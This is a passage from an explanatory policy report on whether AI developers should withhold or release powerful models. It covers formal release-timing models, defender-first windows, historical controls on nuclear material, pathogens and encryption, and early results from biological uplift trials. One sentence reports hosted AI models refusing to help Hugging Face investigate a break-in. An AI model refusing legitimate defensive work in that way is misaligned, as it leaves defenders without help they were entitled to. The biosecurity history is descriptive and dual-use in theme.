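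Suppose α and β both equal 1 and the other parameters keep their baseline values. For safeguarded open weights, the gain in defence is worth about 1.73 and the other benefits 0.74. Subtracting 0.60 for the extra misuse and 0.38 for the irreversible loss gives a G of 1.49, and the threshold is about 0.39. Release is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.6 years on average. Doubling the harm from opportunistic misuse lowers G to 0.89 and raises the threshold to about 0.89, so release is better only if they would find one in less than about thirteen and a half months.

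If opportunistic misuse rises to about three and a half times its baseline, G falls to zero and the threshold disappears. Control is then better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, because release does more harm than good even if those adversaries gain nothing from it. A very large irreversible loss has the same effect. Amodei's pandemic example would be such a case, since a single attack by a previously incapable group could outweigh years of ordinary benefits. If G instead exceeds α × qS / ρ, release is better even if the sophisticated adversaries would never have found a substitute.

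The case for release is therefore always stronger when adversaries can obtain substitutes sooner, but this may never be enough to decide it. An advocate of open release who argues that China's government will have such models anyway must also show that the benefits to everyone else exceed the harm from people who could not otherwise have obtained the technology.

The formal model also gives a reason for a developer to publish default safeguards that experts can remove. At the baseline, these safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, although they don't stop sophisticated adversaries and they reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13 per cent. If they deterred very few people or often obstructed legitimate security work, releasing minimally restricted weights could be better. Their deterrent effect depends on how easily a novice can remove them or download a version with them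 already removed.

### What a defender-first window can achieve

A window helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Commey lets μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection. The chance that they do so at a given moment, while the adversaries still have nothing, is proportional to μ × e^(−μt) × e^(−λS × t). Adding this up over a window of length τ gives the probability of success:

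μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. If adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate (λS) of 0.95, a one-year window succeeds with a probability of about 0.70. If that rate rises to 3, the probability falls to about 0.45. Even an endless window would raise these figures only to 0.72 and slightly above 0.45. In the paper's least favourable example, with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λS = 4), the probability for a one-year window is about 0.11. Developers may therefore do more good by funding patches and engineers than by lengthening the window.

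The probability describes a single representative defender. Commey notes that this leaves out four ways early access can fail: the selected group may not cover everyone at risk, its fixes may not work, installation may be slow, and the model may leak. A large software company could finish its fixes in time while hospitals that use its products remain exposed.

### A different model of release timing

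*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the early-access window in more detail. Its model is also a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. The laboratory decides how long to keep a new model from the adversary, and the two sides then compete over a few software flaws in weekly rounds.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The AI model in use determines the chance of success at each step in a given week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from the patch.

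Because defenders need more time than attackers, giving both sides a better model does not give the defender a lead. Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, imply that an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks, and a defender with Mythos Preview usually ships the patch first.

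When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 in the formal model's units. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed a generation behind, the losses fell to 9.47. Growth on both sides hardly helps the defender here, whereas it eventually did in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. This is because better AI speeds up finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, but users install the patches no faster.

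The best window for Mythos Preview lasted 24 rounds, or 168 days, with two flaws and 12 rounds with one. The length also depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They varied that cost and reported results at a chosen value, so they present the 168 days as an approximate result rather than a precise recommendation for how long to wait.

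They are more confident that some early-access window is better than none. An early release to defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on which pair of successive models they compared. But those simulations accounted only for uncertainty in the success rates. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated these rates by turning real test results into weekly probabilities. The experts' disagreements may understate the true uncertainty, since they all run on the same model and could share the same mistake.

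Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot get the new model, or anything as good, until the window closes. Commey's main addition is to drop that assumption. The chance that an adversary finds a substitute within 168 days is about 35 per cent at the baseline rate (λS) of 0.95 per year, and about 75 per cent at a rate of 3 per year. The advantage that Landolt and colleagues calculate would then often end before the laboratory planned.

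In both papers, the laboratory's interests differ from society's. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a laboratory that loses out by waiting may choose too short a window. Commey describes how a company that sells hosted access protects its subscription revenue by withholding its model, whether or not this makes anyone safer, while a company that wants its model to become a standard may publish too freely because the misuse harms other people. A developer's choice is therefore poor evidence of which policy is safest.

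### Why the winning shares are not probabilities

Commey's full comparison replaces proportional harm with harm that grows faster than adversaries' advantage. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights are close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The units have no meaning outside the model, so only the order matters.

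Since the baseline values are guesses, the paper also varies eleven of them together within chosen ranges and finds the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights are best in 43.8 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 32.1 per cent, controlled access in 15.9 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 8.2 per cent.

The 44 per cent is the share of points at which safeguarded release wins, not the probability that it is the right policy. The method spreads the points evenly across ranges the author chose, and nobody has shown that the real world is equally likely to lie anywhere within them. Changing only the ranges changes the shares. Controlled access wins at 6.25 per cent of the points with narrower ranges and at 30.4 per cent with wider ones, which include more severe misuse and larger irreversible losses. Minimally restricted weights win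 at 0.6 per cent with the narrower ranges and 16.6 per cent with the wider ones.

The scan is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access ranks first at 0.8 per cent of points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and at 38.4 per cent in the quarter with the most. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders, has a weaker effect. Controlled access ranks first at 25.7 per cent of the points where adversaries are slowest and 11.4 per cent of those where they are fastest. Safeguarded open weights rank first at 27.8 per cent of points in the quarter where broad participation adds least to defence, and at 59.0 per cent in the quarter where it adds most.

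In an October 2026 revision of the paper, Commey also varied the size of the other benefits and the difference in irreversible loss between the two open policies. Commey concludes that the ranking depends as much on those benefits and on rare, severe losses as on how fast anyone finds a substitute. A developer that knew exactly whom withholding delays might therefore still not know whether to withhold, which weakens the answer the paper's title seems to imply.

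### Assumptions that could change the result

The model treats the two searches as independent, but adversaries and defenders often obtain a substitute from the same event. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, both could download it on the same day. The formula for discounted access still holds because it averages each group's wait separately. The full ranking does not, because the harm depends on how often adversaries have a capability while defenders lack it. A constant acquisition rate also poorly describes substitutes that arrive suddenly with each major release.

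The formal model also treats access as all or nothing. A group has no useful capability until it finds an adequate substitute, and then it has full capability. In practice, an adversary may already have a model that is nearly as good, or one that finds flaws well but cannot carry out an intrusion. Treating that adversary as having no capability overstates what release would add, while treating its model as a full substitute understates what withholding achieves.

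The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. This is untrue of a model as large as Kimi K3, so Commey tests delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. Open release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to get the model working, for example if a hospital is still looking for a contractor when a criminal group is already running the model on rented machines.

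Other simplifications matter most for catastrophic misuse. The model reduces all opportunistic attackers to a single ongoing harm and all irreversible harm to a single expected loss. It can show what follows if that expected loss is large, but it does not help estimate the chance of a pandemic. Its examples come from cybersecurity, and applying it to biology would require different values and probably a different structure.

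The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey acknowledges using AI tools to develop the text and code. The published code lets others reproduce the calculations, and the main formulas are short enough to check by hand, but neither makes the chosen inputs more realistic.

### What nobody has measured

The paper lists six quantities that a real decision would require:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route.
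2. How much time and money different kinds of defenders need to obtain one that they can legally use.
3. How long defenders take to get from access to tested protection that is in place.
4. How many attackers would become capable only through easy public release, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection comes from broader participation, and how the cost of turning capability into attacks compares with the cost of turning it into protection.
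6. How often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Existing measurements are related to some of these items but don't measure them directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. But a gap between release dates is not an acquisition rate, because an intelligence service might steal a model before any open equivalent exists, and a small charity might need another year after one appears. On the sixth item, hosted models refused to help the company Hugging Face investigate a break-in in a documented case from July 2026, but one incident does not show how often this happens.

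The third item should be the easiest to record, but even there the evidence is incomplete. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, could observe when firms with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws, but not when their customers installed the fixes. The first item may never be known precisely, because adversaries who steal or secretly build a model have strong reasons to hide it.

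Commey therefore recommends that developers write down their estimates, the period they cover and the evidence behind them before a release decision. They should reopen the decision if a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, users remove the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

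## History: AI compared with nuclear material, pathogens and encryption

Commey's model depends on how soon people find substitutes for a withheld technology, which nobody has measured for AI. But governments have spent decades withholding other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop exports of strong encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it, but largely gave up. Governments have restricted samples of dangerous pathogens and left most of the published science open.

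People cite nuclear material, pathogens and encryption as precedents in the debate over AI. The table compares the technologies on seven properties that affect whether control is possible and how burdensome it is.

| Property | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Encryption software | AI models and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Cannot be copied; a plant has to produce every kilogram | Samples grow in a laboratory; sequences copy like any text | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
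| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Samples, equipment and trained people | None once the code exists | Weights: many chips to train, fewer to run. Datasets: often expensive experiments, then chips to train on the results |
| Detectability | High for large plants; radiation helps at borders | Low, because quantities are small and the equipment is common | Very low | High for large training sites; very low for a file on private hardware |
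| Tacit knowledge | Considerable | Considerable | Little to use, much to design | Weights: little to run, more to fine-tune. Datasets: enough to train a useful model |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, from relatively few sites | Vaccines, treatments and public health | Banking, shopping and private communication | Weights: very broad. Datasets: often a single field |
| Possibility of recall | Authorities can count and remove material | Possible for samples, not for sequences or methods | None after publication | None after publication |
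| Speed of defence | No adequate defence | Often years for a vaccine | The software is itself a defence | Often weeks for a software flaw, possibly years for a pathogen |

Published weights are most like encryption software, since both are files that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Training a large model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes scarce equipment in large buildings. How quickly defenders can respond depends on what someone does with the model.

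Datasets differ from weights mainly in how much work the recipient still has to do. Someone who downloads weights can start using them, while someone who downloads measurements of viruses still has to train a model on them. But the data may have taken years of laboratory work to produce, so withholding it can deny an attacker something that more chips couldn't replace. A collection of genetic sequences can also be both training data for a model and a description of a dangerous organism, so datasets overlap with the pathogen category.

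### Nuclear material and the inspectors who count it

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs depend on, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. Enrichment takes a specialised plant and a large supply of uranium, and so far only governments have enriched enough for a bomb. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input that anyone building a bomb must obtain.

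The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check civilian stocks, much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare the amount of material that should be at a site with the amount they measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a site starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 kilograms left, so if inspectors measure 109, one kilogram is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of one per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and visits.

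This accounting would not work for model weights. If a thief copies the file, the developer still has it, so nothing is missing from the closing stock. It could work for AI chips, which have to leave one place to arrive in another.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and data centres to enrichment plants. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors cannot use the techniques that identify uranium by its emissions.

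Sastry and colleagues consider the release of weights a more serious limitation, because they see no obvious nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains a bomb design still needs the fissile material. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but still had no working bomb programme when it gave up the effort in 2003. Published weights, by contrast, let a person with moderate technical skill skip the expensive training. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so people whom chip controls prevent from training a model may still be able to use one.

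Physicists tried to control nuclear knowledge as well. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, asked colleagues to stop publishing results on fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American journals later held back such papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then obtained much of the bomb design from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme.

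*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Two of them disagree somewhat about this secrecy. Katja Grace finds that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably made later censorship easier. Toby Ord is more pessimistic, arguing that even with security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, the main ideas behind an advanced AI system would leak quickly enough for rivals to stay close behind. The nuclear precedent therefore gives much stronger support for controlling a scarce material than for controlling information.

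### The bargain over civilian use

Countries also accept nuclear inspections because they get something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons allow inspections of their civilian nuclear material and promise not to acquire weapons. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers it recognises promise to pursue disarmament.

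The American Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier proposal that offered less, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

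Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, which Hatz also describes, is the nearest AI counterpart to the civilian bargain. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not take part. One of those benefits could be hosted access, which would let a country use a model without holding the weights, just as it can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. However, some governments insist on enriching their own uranium to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and open-weight models appeal for the same reason to people who distrust hosted providers. The offer is also less attractive when a company such as Moonshot gives away a model that is nearly as good.

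Access to civilian nuclear technology has sometimes helped countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and in 1997 the IAEA agreed a model for wider inspections that countries could adopt. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

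Nuclear controls developed in response to failures, over decades in which the basic requirements for a bomb barely changed. Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that AI rules should be in place before powerful model weights are widely available, because nobody could undo the first failure. This is difficult because it usually took a crisis to persuade governments to agree on nuclear controls.

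### Samples, sequences and methods

Controlling a pathogen could mean controlling any of four things: samples of the living organism or virus, which authorities can lock up; its genetic sequence, which people can send as text; written methods for growing, changing or studying it; and the practical skill to make those methods work. Laws mostly cover samples. In the United States, for example, a laboratory needs government approval to hold any agent on an official list. Three disputes over publication raised the question of how far governments should also restrict sequences and methods.

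No laboratory had kept the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million people. Jeffery Taubenberger's team recovered the virus's genetic sequence from preserved autopsy tissue and from the body of a victim buried in frozen ground in Alaska. In October 2005 the team published the last part of the sequence, and a second group, led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported that it had reconstructed the virus and tested it in mice. Shortly before publication, the government asked a new advisory board on biosecurity to examine the papers, and the board unanimously supported publishing them.

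Later that month, the inventors Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the sequence was extremely foolish and compared it to publishing a weapon design. Supporters replied that researchers needed the sequence to understand why the virus had been so deadly and to recognise similar dangers. Within weeks, the government added the reconstructed virus to its list of restricted agents, restricting the samples but leaving the sequence public. There has been no known attack with the virus. Researchers later found that the vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic protected mice against the 1918 strain, so the danger may have fallen since the decision to publish.

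The second dispute was about methods. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of humans to study flu. In December the same American board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

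Officials could not find a workable way to send the missing details to researchers and health agencies with a legitimate need for them. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work in January 2012, and a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence, the American board changed its recommendation. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months.

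The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving unsettled whether such manuscripts need a licence. The United States focused more on the research itself. In 2012 it introduced a policy for reviewing risky experiments it funded, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

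The third case weakened the distinction between samples and sequences. David Evans's group at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not threaten people in the same way, from DNA that a company had synthesized to order. A pharmaceutical company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine helped pay for the work, which reportedly cost about $100,000. Two journals declined the paper. *PLOS ONE* then published it in January 2018, after its committee on research with harmful uses judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

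Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. Its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s. Critics said that the horsepox paper showed anyone with enough skill a way to make smallpox without those laboratories' samples, and that a vaccine developer could have used a natural sample of horsepox instead of synthesizing it. Evans replied that scientists already knew such a synthesis was possible and that governments needed to accept it. The paper stayed public, and attention turned to DNA manufacturers, which can screen their orders.

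In all three cases the scientists eventually published in full. The advisers and journals made their decisions after the experiments were finished and several people already had the results. By then the viruses existed, and withholding a paper could only delay the spread of the method. A developer deciding what to do with a trained model is in a similar position, except that people who could never have repeated the horsepox work can use the model file immediately.

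### What Aum Shinrikyo could not learn from documents

The fourth component, skill, helps explain why public sequences and methods have not led to many attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, university-trained scientists and several years to work before the police stopped it. It tried to make botulinum toxin but failed. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines, which could not cause the intended disease.

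Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Tokyo attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands, though Aum's plans to produce sarin on a much larger scale failed. With the same money and motive, Aum was able to turn written knowledge into a chemical weapon but not a biological one.

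The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons in large quantities. But the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, found that written instructions often did not work when one institute sent them to another. Experienced staff had to travel to the new site and help. Trained specialists needed this help even with a complete set of official documents, so a novice working from published papers would presumably need more.

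Aum suffered from bad management as well as a lack of tacit knowledge. Its leaders valued loyalty over competence, hurried the work and moved people between projects. Secrecy kept its scientists from asking outside experts why something had failed. The case therefore cannot show how much each problem contributed to the failure.

AI could weaken this barrier because, unlike a document, it can respond to a user's particular problem. Someone can describe a failed experiment, ask what went wrong, and try again. A capable adviser might have noticed that Aum had the wrong strain. The user would also not have to tell anyone else about the project, and a model running on private hardware would leave no record with a provider.

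Even so, a model cannot teach everything that an experienced colleague can. Some knowledge has never been written down, so it may be missing from the training data. Physical skill takes practice, and a novice asking for help may leave out the detail that would let an adviser identify the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that an attacker would also have to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and that authorities can intervene at those stages. The historical cases show only that documents were often not enough. They date from before novices could ask a document questions, so we need experiments to settle whether AI changes the result.

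### Encryption and the attempt to control code

Encryption is the closest precedent for controlling a file that anyone can copy. For much of the twentieth century, its main users were governments and armies. As computers spread, businesses and private citizens needed it too, and the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition for export purposes. A State Department official quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) said that wider use would make it easier for foreign targets to keep information from American intelligence, and that terrorists and drug smugglers were among those who could hide their communications.

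In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The US government investigated Zimmermann for several years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him, and by then it could not retrieve the program.

The rules also required an export licence for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code printed on paper. PGP's supporters therefore printed the code in books, shipped the books to Europe, and scanned the pages back into a computer. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop them.

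American companies could export weak encryption more easily than strong encryption. In the mid-1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each additional bit doubles the number of values an attacker might have to try. In 1995 the French programmer Damien Doligez found the key to a message protected by 40-bit encryption in eight days, using computers he had access to at work. American companies therefore had to offer foreign customers products that a determined individual could break, while foreign competitors offered stronger ones. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

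These are substitutes in Commey's sense, and there were so many that the controls were probably delaying few capable adversaries by the end of the decade. The controls harmed everyone else for longer. In 2015, about fifteen years after the policy requiring weak export versions had ended, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported them. An attacker could make them use a weak version and then break it.

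### Daniel Bernstein and his licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought the legal challenge to the controls. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the mathematics. Snuffle was partly a protest against the controls. It showed how to build an encryption system from a one-way hash function, which reduces data to a short code that is hard to reverse and which the government did not restrict. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the paper, the program and his instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department later dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

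The district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, was protected speech under the US Constitution. She then ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional. President Clinton had by then moved the controls to the Department of Commerce, and in 1997 she ruled against the new version too. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one in May 1999.

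The appeal court objected to how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a licence for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral. Courts could not review the final decision, so officials could prevent scientific publication without justifying themselves to anyone independent.

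The case did not definitively establish that governments cannot restrict code, though advocates of open models sometimes cite it as proof. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the government asked a larger group of judges to rehear the appeal, and the court withdrew its 1999 opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government relaxed the rules to let publishers put encryption source code on the internet if they notified the authorities. The court sent the case back, and Bernstein argued that the remaining rules were too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing to bring the claim.

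The withdrawn opinion would be an uncertain guide for AI even if it had remained in force. The judges based their argument on programmers writing source code for other people to read and understand. They did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, was protected. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea, so a court might treat them more like object code. A research paper or a training program would have a better claim to protection. A law with clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would also avoid many of the faults the judges found.

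Court rulings were only one reason for the change in 2000. The controls were costing software companies foreign business, online shopping needed secure payments, and the code was already abroad, which made the controls less effective.

Encryption is a good precedent for how easily AI models can be copied, but a poor one for the harm they can do. Encryption mainly protects its user, and the government objected that it also protected criminals and foreign armies from surveillance. A model that finds software flaws can help its user attack someone else. Encryption software also ran on any ordinary computer, while the largest models need equipment that governments can restrict. The failure of the 1990s controls on encryption is therefore strong evidence that publication is hard to reverse, but only weak evidence that publishing a dangerous model would be safe.

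### The argument for proliferation control

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in detail for treating AI like other technologies capable of mass destruction. They argue that rival powers can deter one another but cannot rely on deterring terrorists, so they should limit what terrorists can obtain. Great powers share this interest even when they distrust each other, as they did with fissile material.

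Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposed AI controls on existing weapons controls. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, protect the most dangerous model weights as they protect weapons secrets, and encourage AI companies to refuse malicious users as DNA synthesis companies refuse suspicious orders. The comparison with uranium assumes that computing power largely determines what a model can do, and they cite as evidence a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used and performance on standard tests. They also credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare.

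The history of nuclear controls gives some support for controlling AI in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors one of the clearest historical models for governing advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues add that the world has produced a great deal of nuclear power without any nuclear terrorism. Even if a few determined governments, such as North Korea's, get around a control system, it can still be useful against terrorists, who have fewer resources.

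### The argument against it

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the danger but rejects this remedy. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the comparison with uranium fails because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling. Each year's best model may cost more than the last, so its developers remain few and easy to find. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and that becomes cheaper every year.

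Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train at first and the price falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $11 million after two years and about $400,000 after five. Toner asks readers to imagine nuclear technology improving so that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

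The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite does not rebut this objection. More computing power can produce better models even as better methods reduce the computing power needed to match older ones. Restricting chips can therefore limit who builds the leading models without keeping older capabilities from spreading.

Kapoor and Narayanan object for related reasons. They see no physical bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium that bombs depend on, which made nuclear control at least partly enforceable. They argue that to make controls work, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even hosted access, then keep extending its powers as the technology changed. They also think it is dangerous to rely on one chokepoint, since a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious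 AI* (2025) likewise says that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy".

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover. Their example is the history of computer security. After the first internet worms, companies improved their software, tested it automatically and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had a large advantage for a time and that AI could put hospitals, schools and power grids in real danger. The example is harder to apply to pandemics, where even a brief advantage for attackers could be disastrous.

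Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to strengthen computer networks, disease monitoring and vaccine production, and she supports limited measures to lengthen it, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a time. Commey's defender-first window serves a similar purpose, though Toner's preparations would involve many people who never use the model.

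The two camps therefore disagree less about a delay of a year or two than about permanent control. The historical cases support Toner on permanent control. It worked best for nuclear material, which nobody could copy and which remained necessary as technology improved. Published weights have neither property. But a temporary delay helps only if someone uses the time, and Toner concedes that rapid progress in AI could make the delay too short. In that case, Hendrycks and colleagues would still be right about the danger, but perhaps neither policy would contain it.

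### Too few cases to settle the matter

Historical comparisons can suggest how a policy might fail, but rarely show what would have happened without it. Hatz notes this problem in the nuclear literature, where scholars have only one history to study and an incomplete record of it. Inspections and export controls may have kept the number of nuclear powers low, but many countries may also have decided they did not want a bomb, or relied on an ally that had one. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that people give supply restrictions too much credit, because many states could build centrifuges themselves if they chose to.

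The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of an event is the same every year, then n years without one are enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any annual chance above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Eighty years without nuclear terrorism rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, an annual chance above about 3.7 per cent. The limit is about 13 per cent for the 21 years since the 1918 influenza sequence was published, and about 31 per cent for the eight years since the horsepox paper. The true chances are probably lower, but the absence of attacks alone cannot prove it. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, although DNA synthesis has become cheaper and AI may be changing what novices can do.

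The choice of cases creates a further bias. The three biology cases are well known because they involved published papers and public arguments. Scientists who quietly decided against an experiment, or left out a dangerous detail, do not appear in the record, so there is no group of withheld papers to compare with the published ones. Secret weapons programmes are also missing. The Soviet programme was very large, yet outsiders learned most of what they know about it from defectors and after the Soviet Union collapsed.

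Even the encryption controls are hard to judge fully, because the harm they did was public but most of the record of their main benefit is secret. They led to lost sales, weak software and a long court case. The main benefit would have been that American intelligence could read messages from people who had no stronger program. The controls may have delayed some of those people from getting one for years, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI weights cannot learn how many from the public history.

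## Trials of what models add to biological capability

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had documents, but they could not ask an outside expert why an experiment had failed. Uplift trials test whether an AI model can provide that kind of help. Researchers give one group a model and a similar group only the internet, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference between their results. Without the internet group, researchers could not tell whether a novice who succeeded with a model would have done as well with a search engine.

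How much a model adds to biological capability depends heavily on the task. Answering a question takes knowledge, while planning an experiment also requires choosing the right steps and their order. Laboratory work requires carrying out those steps by hand, noticing when one has failed, and working out why. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, finds that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

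### Answering questions and writing plans

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with models or without them. With models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This is a little more than a threefold rise; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2 per cent.

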